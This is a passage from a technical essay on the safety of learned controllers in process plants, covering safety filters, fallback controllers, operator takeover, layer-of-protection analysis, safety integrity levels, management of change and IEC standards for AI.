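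The threshold determines how often the test raises false alarms. If the readings are normally distributed and the test runs once a minute with independent readings, a threshold of 9.2 gives about 14 false alarms a day, and a threshold of 21.3 gives one a month. Real readings are neither independent nor exactly normal, so engineers have to set the threshold using data from normal operation. The test will also raise false alarms whenever the plant enters a harmless state that is missing from that data, such as a new product grade.

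A test for unfamiliar inputs can flag inputs that the network handles correctly and miss ones that it gets wrong. For example, a fall in the column's pressure makes a temperature-based soft sensor overestimate the purity, but the test raises no alarm because both thermometers read low together, as they often do in the training data.

### Limits on the output

After the model has calculated an action, software can limit its size and how fast it changes:

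u_min ≤ u(k) ≤ u_max and |u(k) − u(k−1)| ≤ r.

These limits need no information about the model, and they gain time, as in the level example where a 10% limit on outflow gave the operator two and a half hours. They don't catch an error that stays small or grows slowly.

A rate limit also delays correct commands, which can destabilise a loop or make it overshoot. On the plant in the worked example, with a perfect sensor and K = 10, y overshoots the target by 0.5 after a deviation of 5 units. If the valve can move by at most one unit per sample, the overshoot is 1.5, because the valve is still far from its ordinary position when y reaches the target. The stability proof for the unlimited loop doesn't cover this behaviour, so engineers have to include the limit in the proof or test the loop with the limit switched on.

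### Safety filters

A fixed limit can't account for the plant's current state. Opening a steam valve fully may be harmless when a reactor is cold and dangerous when it is hot. A safety filter uses a plant model to check whether each action is safe in the current state, and changes it if necessary.

The predictive form of the filter resembles MPC. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes it for learned controllers. In Yin and colleagues' version for a linear plant, the filter receives a proposed action û and finds moves u_0 to u_(N−1) that minimise ‖û − u_0‖². The predicted plant must stay within its limits at every step and end in a terminal safe set, a region where a known controller can keep it indefinitely. The filter then applies u_0, which equals û if û is safe.

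Suppose y must not exceed 1 for the plant in the worked example, and a faulty policy always outputs u = 5. The filter needs to look only one step ahead for this plant, and it limits u to at most 10 − 9y. At y = 0.9, it reduces u from 5 to 1.9, which brings the next y to 1. From then on it reduces u to 1, which keeps y at 1.

A cruder design, often called a shield, replaces any unsafe action with a fixed backup action. With a backup of u = 0, y swings between about 0.52 and 0.97, and the valve jumps between 0 and 5. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of such oscillations at the edge of the safe region.

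The filter avoids the oscillation but leaves the plant on its limit, with no margin for error. If the reading is 0.05 too low, y settles at 1.045. Barrier functions, another form of filter, can slow the approach to the limit. If h is the distance to the limit, they require h(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(k), so with γ = 0.5 the plant can cover at most half the remaining distance per sample. They don't help with a steady sensor error, because the measured y still ends up on the limit.

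One remedy is to apply the condition to every state that the measurements allow, as *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) does. If the reading could be 0.05 too low, the filter has to assume that it is. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) calculate the set of possible states when an attacker has falsified too many sensors for anyone to determine the true state. As that set grows, the filter has to restrict the policy more, and eventually no single action may be safe for every state in it.

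#### How well filters work in simulation

Yin and colleagues compared a conventional predictive filter, a filter made from an ordinary neural network, and their own, which has the same structure as the conventional filter but uses reinforcement learning to set its constraints. They added random noise to a controller's commands and measured the percentage of steps in which the plant was outside its limits. The cart-pole in the table is a standard test in which a moving cart balances a pole.

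| Test | No filter | Conventional filter | Ordinary network | Learned constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four linked tanks, noise level 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four linked tanks, noise level 5 | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cart-pole held in place, noise level 8 | 85% | Found no safe plan | 10% | 0% |
| Cart-pole on a moving target, noise level 5 | 23% | 68% | 0% | 0% |

The tanks are the closest of these systems to a process plant, and on them the conventional filter was at least as good as the learned one. It prevented every violation in both tests and changed the commands less (a total squared change of 4.0 against 15.5 at noise level 1). Plants with a good linear model gain little from the learned filter in this comparison.

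In the cart-pole tests with a moving target, the conventional filter roughly tripled the violations. Its linearised model of a nonlinear system may explain part of this. Yin and colleagues blame its short prediction horizon, which let it steer the system into states from which no safe plan existed. The filter also reached such states on a simpler system for which its model was exact. In theory, that can't happen if a filter starts in a safe state and has a valid terminal set, because the rest of the previous plan always remains available. The terminal set was therefore probably inadequate.

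Engineers have to decide beforehand what the filter does when it finds no safe plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a recovery step that relaxes the limits just enough for a plan to exist, then guides the plant back inside the original limits.

Yin and colleagues' learned filter has a certificate, a calculation that can show that no permitted action takes the plant out of its safe region. But the calculation requires an accurate linear model of the plant, and the training method was meant to avoid the need for one. It also assumes that the filter solves its optimisation problem completely, whereas the fast version stops after a fixed number of steps, such as ten. The zeros in the table come from simulations and are not guaranteed by the certificate.

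A filter can be much more effective at preventing violations than penalties in training. On another cart-pole test, *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an unprotected policy was outside its limits in 23.0% of steps. Penalising violations reduced this only to 21.8%, while a barrier filter reduced it to zero with no loss of reward. Across the paper's test systems, the filter's prediction error was the best indicator of how well it worked.

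Policies also benefit from training with the safety filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that this improved performance and reduced chattering (rapid switching of the control signal). A policy trained without it may keep outputting actions that the filter rejects.

In *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, Bo, Yin and Liu (2023) tested a related method on a simulated chemical reactor. They calculated a control invariant set, the states from which some sequence of actions can keep the reactor within its limits forever. When the policy's action would take the reactor out of this set, the software retrains the policy and can fall back on a table of safe actions. A follow-up, *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023), extended the guarantee to uncertain conditions, using a reactor model with two state variables.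 A distillation column has far more state variables, and calculating the set for it would run into the same obstacle as reachability analysis.

### Switching to a fallback

If the checks reject the model altogether, a conventional controller has to take over while it can still recover the plant. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the learned policy acts only in states from which the backup controller could return the plant to a known safe region within N steps, and otherwise the backup acts. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes similar shields that always keep a plan for returning to a region where a stabilising controller works.

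The recovery rule allows a small risk at each step, and these risks add up. To keep the total below 1% over a day of one-minute steps, the software has to limit the risk at each step to about 1 in 144,000. Few plant models are accurate enough to justify a limit this low.

A run-time check has to leave the fallback enough time to prevent a trip. Suppose a column has 5 m³ of space below its trip level, and liquid flows in at 20 m³ an hour when a learned policy wrongly shuts the outlet valve. The valve takes six minutes to open fully, at a steady rate, and then passes 25 m³ an hour. While it opens, another 0.8 m³ collects before the outflow matches the inflow, so the fallback has to take over within 12.6 minutes of the valve shutting. A check that waits until only 0.5 m³ of space remains will transfer control too late to prevent the trip.

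The transfer should normally not move the valve suddenly. If the valve is 60% open and the fallback PI controller, left to itself, has calculated 35%, switching would cause a jump of 25 points. To prevent this, the software keeps adjusting the controller's stored sum while the learned policy is in charge, so that

stored sum = actual valve position − K·error.

The fallback's first output then equals the current valve position, and the valve moves gradually from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

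But starting smoothly from a badly wrong valve position wastes time. If it makes the valve take 15 minutes to open instead of six, another 2 m³ collects while the valve opens, rather than 0.8 m³, and the deadline falls from 12.6 minutes to nine. The fallback should be allowed to move the valve abruptly when the process is close to a limit.

Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the learned model. If the software returns control as soon as a reading falls back below its threshold, a reading near that threshold can cause repeated switching between the controllers. A lower threshold for returning, a waiting period or an operator's approval prevents this.

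#### How often fallbacks succeed

In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to recognise states from which a policy would fail, and a backup policy to take over in those states. In simulations of robots, vehicles and aircraft, this prevented 82.6% to 100% of the failures their attacks would have caused. The reward differed from the original policy's by only about 6% on average.

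The shield was less effective against attacks designed for the policy and shield together. For a simulated humanoid robot, it stopped 91.9% of the original attacks, but when the researchers searched again with the shield in place, they found only 23% fewer unsafe states than before. They also point out that no backup policy can recover from some states, such as when a robot already has too much forward momentum to stay upright.

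Screening policies more carefully before use can avoid some fallback interventions. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tests each trained policy in simulation and then accepts it, rejects it or abstains, in which case a PID or MPC controller runs the plant. On simulated papermaking and the Tennessee Eastman process, 4.4% of the accepted policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method and 16.4% for *DEPLOY-RL* without the option to abstain.

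By the same measure, a robust MPC controller, the type used as the fallback, also failed in 11.2% of cases, and an ordinary PID controller failed in 22.3%. A familiar controller can therefore be a worse choice than a well-tested policy, so engineers should test the fallback under the same conditions as the learned model.

Jang and colleagues' method also depends on operating conditions that the owner specifies in advance. When the actual conditions differed by 10%, the share of unsafe acceptances rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. When they differed by 30%, the share was 19.4%, or 9.2% with regular recalibration. An owner who underestimates sensor drift by a third would lose most of the method's advantage.

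### When operators take over

If there is no automatic fallback, or if it fails too, an operator has to take over. In the column example, a level alarm set 2 m³ above normal would sound six minutes after the policy shut the valve. The operator would then have 6.6 minutes to find the cause, take control and start opening the valve. A display showing the failed check, the suspect instruments and the current valve position would save some of that time.

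Reliable automation also gives operators less practice. If a plant needs a manual takeover twice a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew will face one every two and a half years on average. Before a learned policy ran the Japanese column for almost a year, the column depended on experienced operators to set its valves by hand. Operators who have only monitored the policy won't acquire that skill, and those who had it may lose it. Simulator exercises and planned periods of manual control can preserve the skill, but manual control gives up some of the savings that justified the policy.

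Frequent handovers would give more practice but disturb production. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the fallback took over in 11.4% of episodes. A papermaking episode lasts eight hours, so at that rate a mill running day and night would switch to its fallback about every three days.

### A drift that stays inside every limit

Suppose the thermometer at the top of the methanol column drifts downwards by 0.02 °C a day, and the soft sensor raises its purity estimate by 0.1 points for each 0.1 °C of cooling. The estimate would rise by 0.02 points a day, but integral action keeps it at the set-point of 99.0% by cutting the reflux. The true purity falls and the column top warms, which cancels the drift in the reading. After 30 days, the thermometer shows the same temperature as on the first day, but the true purity has fallen to 98.4%.

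| Check | Limit | Value on day 30 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature range | 60–70 °C | Same reading as on day 1 | Pass |
| Temperature change | 0.5 °C per minute | Normal noise only | Pass |
| Valve position | 30–70% open | 47%, down from 50% | Pass |
| Valve movement | 1 point per minute | 3 points in a month | Pass |
| Safety filter | Predicted purity at least 98.8% | 99.0% | Pass |
| Laboratory sample | Purity at least 98.8% | 98.4% | Fail |

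Tighter range and rate limits would not help, because the controller's corrections hide the drift. The safety filter passes every action because it calculates purity from the faulty thermometer. A fallback PID controller using the same thermometer would hold the product at the same wrong purity. Checks that share an instrument can't each receive full credit as protection (see the next section).

A second thermometer a few trays below would show the true warming. If the two readings normally have a correlation of 0.99 and each varies by 0.3 °C, the familiarity test, set to give one false alarm a month, would raise an alarm after about ten days. The test would not show which thermometer was wrong, and it would raise no alarm if both had drifted together.

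Comparing averages of laboratory samples with the soft sensor, rather than single results, can reveal the drift sooner. If each result has a random error of 0.1 points, a single result has to differ from the soft sensor by 0.3 points before the difference can be distinguished from random error, and the drift takes 15 days to reach that size. If the laboratory analyses six samples a day, their average has to differ by only 0.12 points, which the drift reaches in about a week. A daily check at this threshold produces roughly one false alarm a year.

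## What process safety practice requires around a control loop

A fault in one shared instrument can disable several run-time checks at once, so plants also need protection that works when the control system fails. Process safety engineers use a standard method to decide how much protection each hazard needs. The method applies to any controller, but some of the numbers usually used in it come from experience with conventional controllers.

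### From hazards to integrity levels

Plants usually start with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team works through the plant one section at a time and asks what would happen if each variable went wrong, using guide words such as "more", "less", "no" and "reverse". For "more pressure" in a reactor, the team might list a controller that wrongly shuts the vent valve as a cause, a burst vessel as the consequence, and an alarm, a trip and a relief valve as safeguards. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, says in its *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* that such an analysis depends on good judgement, so the team needs to document its assumptions.

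A learned controller can undermine the team's assumption that a control failure involves only one valve. A PID loop moves one valve, so the team can ask what happens if that valve opens or shuts by mistake. A learned policy that controls four valves can set several wrong at once, and a reactor that can withstand either too much feed or too little cooling might not withstand both. If each valve can be wrongly open, wrongly shut or normal, there are 80 abnormal combinations, and only 8 of them involve a single valve.

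For the most serious scenarios, engineers follow the HAZOP with a layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They multiply the frequency of the initiating event, such as a control failure, by each protection layer's probability of failing when needed. The method assumes that the accident happens only if every layer fails, according to teaching slides from Purdue University. Multiplying the probabilities also requires the layers to fail independently, because a second layer adds no protection against a fault that disables both.

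If the resulting frequency is higher than the owner will tolerate, the plant needs another layer. That layer is often a safety instrumented function, one task of the safety instrumented system, such as shutting off the feed when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in process plants, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC (2003), the standard's first edition, defines these levels for functions that act only on demand.

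| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The IEC tells plants to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because it is hard to achieve and maintain. The standard does not set the tolerable frequency. According to Kenexis, a safety consultancy whose president has worked on the standard's American committee since 1994, some countries set numerical limits on the risk to people outside the plant, while the United States leaves the decision to the operating company.

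### Limits on what ordinary control may claim

IEC 61511 limits the reliability that engineers may assume for the basic process control system. When its failure is the initiating event, they may not assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years. Most companies round this to 0.1 a year. When the control system serves as a protection layer, engineers may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets the same limit on the failure rate.

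Kenexis considers 0.1 failures a year pessimistic for an ordinary loop, because even a very small plant with 100 loops would then have ten failures a year. It still defends the limit because an owner who claims a lower rate is in effect claiming that the loop meets SIL 1, and would have to design, operate and test it to the standard. The figure also has to cover human errors, such as leaving a loop in manual mode, which hardware statistics omit.

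Under the limit, an owner may not assume that a learned controller fails less often than once in 11 years, but the limit is not evidence that the controller does that well. The figure is pessimistic for PID loops because plants have run very large numbers of them for decades. It could be optimistic for learned controllers, which lack a comparable record.

The 2016 edition also limits how many times one analysis can count the control system. If a control failure is the initiating event, engineers may credit only one protection layer that runs through the control system. If the initiating event is something else, such as a pump failure, they may credit two. Kenexis uses the example of a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system might regulate the flow, sound an alarm when the tubes get hot, and turn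 the flame down when the flow is low. If the flow controller fails, engineers can credit the alarm or the flame reduction, but not both. They would probably have to choose the alarm, because the flame reduction uses the same flow sensor as the failed controller.

This rule reduces the credit available for the filters and fallbacks described in the previous section. Suppose a safety filter, a fallback PID controller and an operator alarm all run through the control system. If the learned controller's failure is the initiating event, only one of the three can count as a protection layer. Engineers could instead treat the filter and fallback as parts of the controller and estimate how often the combination fails, but then neither can count as a protection layer.

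A standby computer running a copy of the same network does not count as a separate layer either. Kenexis notes that a standby takes over only when the system detects a fault in the main controller. If the network calculated a wrong valve position while running normally, the standby would not take over, and its copy would calculate the same wrong position.

### An overpressure case

Suppose high pressure could burst a reactor vessel, and the owner will tolerate this no more than twice in a million years. If the pressure controller fails and the pressure rises, an alarm prompts an operator to act. If the pressure keeps rising, a safety function shuts off the feed, and a relief valve opens as the last protection.

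The control system fails 0.1 times a year. HSE assumes that an operator typically fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10, and AIChE's *Examples of Active IPLs* uses 1 in 100 for a relief valve. Without the safety function, the vessel would burst

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year,

or 100 times in a million years. That is 50 times the tolerable frequency, so the safety function may fail at most 1 time in 50, which is within SIL 1.

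Now suppose the owner installs a learned controller that causes one demand a year, a rate assumed for this example. (A demand is an occasion when the protection has to act.) The safety function must now fail no more than 1 time in 500, which requires SIL 2. If the alarm also reads the soft sensor that gave the controller a wrong value, it will probably stay silent when the operator needs it, so it can't be credited as protection. The safety function must then fail no more than 1 time in 5,000, which requires SIL 3.

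| | Ordinary controller | Learned controller | Learned controller, alarm on the same soft sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands per year | 0.1 | 1 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
| Alarm response fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | Always |
| Relief valve fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Safety function may fail | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Level required | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Expected trips | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 10 years | 1 a year |

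Giving the alarm its own pressure gauge would bring the requirement back to SIL 2 and probably cost much less than building a SIL 3 function.

A higher level also requires more testing or better equipment. A safety function is idle most of the time, so it can fail without anyone noticing. If dangerous faults occur λ times a year on average and technicians test the function every T years, its average probability of failing when needed is about λT/2. With one such fault in 25 years, a yearly test gives 1 in 50 and a test every five weeks gives 1 in 500. Testing alone may not be enough, because the standards also require a minimum tolerance of hardware faults, according to HSE. HSE's rule of thumb is to test about ten times as often as demands occur, which is also every five weeks for the function that trips once a year.

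The individual numbers are rough. In AIChE's table, published failure probabilities for relief valves range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. Process Improvement Institute's *Estimates of accident frequency per scenario and per site* warns practitioners not to believe the arithmetic, because nobody can properly define the error bands at such low frequencies. The comparison between the columns is more trustworthy, because ten times as many demands require a safety function ten times as reliable, whatever the relief valve's true failure probability.

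### Why data on the controller's failure rate are scarce

HSE expects a control system's claimed failure rate to be based on operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis, or data from industry databases. All three are hard to get for a learned controller.

Few plants have given learned models direct control, and Yokogawa and its customers published no count of failures or overrides. A single plant also takes a long time to collect enough experience. In the overpressure case with a working alarm, SIL 1 is sufficient for up to 0.2 demands a year and SIL 2 for up to 2. To show with 95% confidence that the demand rate is within these limits, the plant would have to run without a demand for 15 years for SIL 1 or 18 months for SIL 2.

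A reliability analysis of hardware combines the failure rates of parts such as sensors, cards and valves. A network's wrong outputs have no fixed rate, because they depend on its inputs. The network might cause no demands for a year on one feed and several in the first week on another. Data from several plants are also difficult to pool, since each plant has its own model and operating conditions. After retraining, operating experience with the old weights may not apply to the new ones.

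### The argument that the safety system is untouched

A separate safety system is better protection than any evidence about a neural network. Supporters of learned control can therefore accept this uncertainty and still argue that the controller is safe to use, because it runs entirely within the basic process control system, leaves the safety system untouched, and can at worst trip the plant. This argument holds only if the safety system is independent, demands on it do not become more frequent, every serious hazard has a trip, and trips are harmless.

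#### Independence

In 2017 attackers installed malware known as Triton on the safety system of a plant in the Middle East. An indictment summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that they designed it to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal, but that it caused a fault that led the safety system to shut the plant down twice. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that the attackers reached the safety system through the plant's business and control networks.

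The attack shows that a separate safety system is not independent if an attacker can reach it through other networks, though neither account mentions a learned controller. A LOPA calculation assumes that two layers fail together only by chance. If an attacker disables the safety function and then disturbs the process, that function's probability of failure is 1, whatever its SIL. A spring-loaded relief valve would still work, because it has no network connection.

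A learned controller may add connections if engineers send it readings from the safety system, retrain it on an outside server or let the supplier adjust it remotely. The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks and using one-way gateways for any data they send out. According to Kenexis, IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment of the safety system since 2016.

Layers can also fail together without an attack. Kenexis describes two flow sensors whose separate connections to the same pipe can both plug for the same reason. A single bypass switch can disable several devices if someone leaves it on by mistake.

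HSE advises plants to measure the dangerous variable as directly as possible. It warns about gauges that infer level from pressure, because changes in the liquid's density affect the reading. Density changes also affected the reading at Texas City, though the instrument there was of a different type. A soft sensor also infers its value, so it is a poor choice for triggering a trip when a direct measurement is available.

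#### Frequency of demands

IEC requires a safety function's specification to state the assumed sources and rate of demands. HSE adds that control failures should not place demands on the protection at a rate its designers did not anticipate. If a learned controller raises the demand rate tenfold, as in the overpressure case, the safety system may no longer be adequate, even though nobody has altered it.

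Demands can also become more frequent when the controller works as intended. Suppose the pressure follows a normal distribution around its set-point, with independent readings once a minute, and the trip is five standard deviations above the set-point. The pressure then reaches the trip about once in seven years. If an optimiser moves the set-point one standard deviation closer, the pressure reaches the trip about 17 times a year. Real readings are not independent, so the actual frequencies would differ, but the increase would still be steep.

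By contrast, a controller that reduced the variation by a fifth would almost eliminate such demands if the set-point stayed where it was. But owners often want better control so that they can run the process closer to a limit. If they moved the set-point a fifth of the way towards the trip, the demand rate would return to its old value.

#### Hazards without a trip

Designers provide trips only for the hazards they have identified, and some hazards are difficult to stop with a trip. HSE gives the example of a batch sequence that controls reagent quantities. If the wrong quantities could cause an unintended reaction, the plant needs protection other than the control system. A pressure trip that shuts off the feed may act too late because the reagents are already in the vessel.

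Slow damage may never trigger a trip. A controller that runs a furnace slightly hotter for months can shorten the life of its tubes while keeping the temperature within limits. Operators who used to set the valve by hand might have noticed or avoided this. If the HAZOP team never listed the operators' caution as a safeguard, nobody would record that it was lost when the learned controller took over. HSE's guidance describes a learning system for direct process control as novel and calls for an adequate assessment of its risks.

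#### The risks of a trip

After a trip, operators have to restart the plant, and the Texas City explosion happened during a start-up. According to Kenexis, operators must purge a fired heater's firebox and relight it, and the interruption can also force them to restart a reactor or column. Some companies therefore delay the heater's trip and let the control system turn the flame down first.

Suppose each restart has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident. With the ordinary controller in the overpressure case, the plant trips about once in 100 years, so restarts cause one accident in a million years. With the learned controller and the shared soft sensor, the plant trips once a year, and restarts cause 100 accidents in the same period. That is 50 times the frequency the owner tolerates for the burst vessel. A SIL 3 function would not reduce this risk, because the plant has to restart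 after every successful trip.

Trips on several units can also combine to create a hazard. The IEC requires designers to identify states that are safe individually but dangerous together, such as several vessels releasing gas to one flare. A learned controller that coordinates several units could upset them all at once.

The argument that the plant stays safe because the safety system is untouched is therefore strongest for a controller with narrow limits on a single unit, where every serious hazard has a trip with its own sensor. It is weakest for an optimiser that runs several connected units close to their operating limits.

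### Management of change

Plants review modifications through "management of change". United States rules for highly hazardous processes require this procedure for every change except a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024). Before any change, the owner must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the time it needs and who must authorise it.

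The changes that OSHA's guidance lists for review include revisions to computer programs, changes to alarms and interlocks, and changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality. On this reading, replacing a PID loop with a learned controller clearly counts. Moving a model from advisory mode to closed loop should count too, even if its weights stay the same, because an operator no longer decides whether to act on its output.

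Britain's HSE expects plants to consider change control for their control systems and, for protection systems, also to verify that each modification maintains the required integrity. IEC 61511 requires a modification procedure for the safety system itself. A new controller can affect that system without altering it, because the safety function's specification assumes a demand rate that the controller may change.

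Practice may be less strict. Kenexis says that companies generally don't have to follow management of change for an ordinary control loop, and gives this as one reason for the pessimistic limit on failure rates. A plant that works this way could replace a network's weights with as little review as it gives a change to a PID controller's tuning.

#### Whether each retraining is a change

Under the definition of replacement in kind, whether retraining counts as a change depends on the design specification. If the specification requires only a typical error below 0.1 points of purity, a retrained soft sensor could meet it and still have a slope that makes the loop unstable. If the specification fixes every weight, each retraining is a change. HSE's guidance on safety-related systems counts parameter settings as software, which favours the stricter reading.

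Reviewing every retraining is practical for a model that engineers update twice a year, hardly practical for one that retrains every night, and impossible for one that adjusts its weights with each new measurement. The owner could instead review the retraining procedure once. The approval would state which data the software may use, how far the model's outputs and slopes may move, which tests each new version must pass, and when the software must return to the old version. Any change outside these limits would need a full review.

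This is a reasonable solution, provided the software compares each version with the one engineers originally approved, not with the previous night's. If each nightly retraining raises a soft sensor's slope by 0.2%, starting from 1, the slope reaches the example plant's stability limit of 1.9 (at K = 10) after about 320 nights. OSHA's guidance allows a checklist for changes that are minor and well understood, but a small change in weights is well understood only if tests show how it affects the loop.

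Changes to the plant, such as a larger valve or a recalibrated thermometer, should also prompt a review of the model. OSHA also treats operation outside the established limits as a change, so an optimiser shouldn't explore beyond them without approval. The agency warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent if they have no time limit. A trial of a learned controller therefore needs an end date and a plan for restoring the old controller.

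### Evidence for a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument that a plant is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. HSE's *Safety report assessment technical criteria* requires a safety report to link the site's major accident hazards clearly to the measures against them, and to show how those measures prevent foreseeable failures. The criteria cover design, construction, operation, maintenance and modification. A safety case for a learned controller would need evidence for at least the following claims.

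| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know which hazards the controller can cause | A new HAZOP that covers wrong movements of several valves, including during start-up | The HAZOP for the old controller |
| The loop behaves well throughout its permitted range | Step tests on the plant, simulated faults, and a stability proof whose premises hold there | Accuracy on held-out records |
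| Demands are no more frequent than the safety system allows | Counts of demands and operator takeovers, with hours in service and model versions | A period without accidents |
| Protection layers do not share the controller's faults | A list of the sensors, processors, power supplies and networks that each layer uses | Separate cabinets |
| The fallback acts in time | Timed tests from the most difficult states it has to handle | A smooth transfer in normal operation |
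| Retraining keeps the controller within its approved limits | Tests of each version against the approved original | A lower prediction error than last month's version |

At first, an owner will have little evidence of how often the controller will cause demands on the safety function. The owner can assume a high rate, design the safety function for it, and run the controller in advisory mode before closing the loop. Advisory mode reveals some bad recommendations, but it can't show how often the controller would cause demands in closed loop, because operators decide which recommendations to follow.

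Once the loop is closed, the plant should count every demand, including those that operators resolve after an alarm. In the overpressure case, nine out of ten demands end this way when the alarm works, so a count of trips alone would miss most of them. The safety case should also state in advance how many demands would make the owner withdraw the controller. If the true rate is one a year, as the calculation assumes, the chance of four or more demands in one year is 2%. An owner who sees four should return to the old controller until engineers have found the cause.

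## Standards and regulation for learned models in plants

Few binding rules deal directly with learned controllers. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, assumes that people specify and write the software. IEC 61511 is its counterpart for process plants. Committees are extending IEC 61508 to learned models, but most of that work is still in draft and concerns the safety system much more than ordinary control.

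### How IEC 61508 treats software

A mistake in a program causes a failure whenever the conditions that expose it occur, until someone corrects the design. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure. Unlike hardware wear, such failures have no natural rate for engineers to measure, so the standard instead regulates how a team develops the software, with more demanding techniques for higher safety integrity levels.

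IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the voting draft of the next edition's software part, sets out the steps for developing safety-related software. The team specifies what each safety function has to do, designs the architecture, writes the code, tests the modules separately and together, and validates the result. The draft has separate requirements for later modifications and development tools.

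Suppose the specification requires the feed valve to close when the pressure exceeds 28 bar. In conventional software, a reviewer can find the line of code that compares the pressure with 28 and the tests at 27.9 and 28.1 bar. A neural network trained to recognise dangerous pressure rises has no such line because its behaviour comes from the training data, and changing one weight can alter the output for many inputs.

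ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report of January 2024, examines how well the standard's techniques suit AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Black-box tests, interface tests and performance tests apply to learned models as they do to other software. Coding standards and restricted programming languages work for the libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic, but are very difficult to apply to the model itself. Formal proof is possible for parts of an application but hardly for the whole.

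The report also describes stateless design, in which software keeps no memory between samples, as inappropriate for AI. That seems too broad, since a network that reads only the current measurements is stateless.

A team can satisfy IEC 61508 for the processor, the compiler and the libraries without establishing much about the weights, which determine the model's output. The standard's 2010 edition mentions AI as a way to correct faults in running software, and advises against it above SIL 1. According to TR 5469, that entry is under review.

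### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies a learned model by its effect on safety (the usage level) and by how well existing methods can verify it. The plant examples in this table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the learned model | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automatic decisions possible | A network that trips the feed |
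| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network that diagnoses faults in the trip's sensors |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, whose function can decide automatically | A network that helps engineers choose a trip threshold |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, whose function cannot decide automatically | A network that helps engineers design an emergency display |
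| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and prevented from affecting it | A forecaster on an isolated computer |

The technology class describes how far engineers can verify the model. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. No such methods are known for Class III. One product can contain components from several classes, such as a Class II network that runs on Class I libraries.

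The report gives no numerical test for assigning a class, so engineers have to justify their choice. A linear soft sensor with three inputs could reasonably be Class I because a reviewer can check its whole formula. A small recurrent network with a stability proof and a known operating range might be Class II. A large policy that nobody can test adequately would be Class III, and according to the report, no adequate set of requirements is known for such a model at any level from A1 to C.

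At those levels, the classification also assumes that all learning takes place offline, during development. Only level D allows a model to keep learning in use. A soft sensor that retrains itself every night and affects the demand rate therefore falls outside the scheme, unless engineers treat each retrained version as a new development and test it before use.

### Three cases in a process plant

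A soft sensor in ordinary control usually belongs at level C. TR 5469 illustrates this level with a change in the demand rate on a safety function, and in the overpressure example a learned controller raised that rate from 0.1 to 1 a year. To claim level D, the owner would have to show that no error in the sensor's estimate can affect the safety function, which is difficult if the estimate is used to move a valve.

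The level can also change without any change to the model. If engineers connect the same soft sensor to an alarm that counts as protection, the sensor becomes part of that protection and is closer to A2, since an operator decides how to respond. Using a separate gauge for the alarm would return the soft sensor to level C.

A learned optimiser supervised by a conventional safety function is also at level C. The safety function can be ordinary Class I software, so the owner doesn't need to prove that the optimiser always chooses well. But the optimiser can still weaken the protection by running the plant closer to the trip point.

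In the earlier pressure example, moving the set-point one standard deviation closer to the trip raised the demand rate from about one in seven years to 17 a year. Suppose the safety function develops one dangerous fault in 25 years on average, and technicians test it yearly. Before the move, the safety function fails on about 1 demand in 50, so a demand goes unprotected about once in 350 years. After the move, the next demand comes about three weeks after a fault, usually long before the next test. Almost every fault then leads to an unprotected demand, so unprotected demands occur about once in 25 years.

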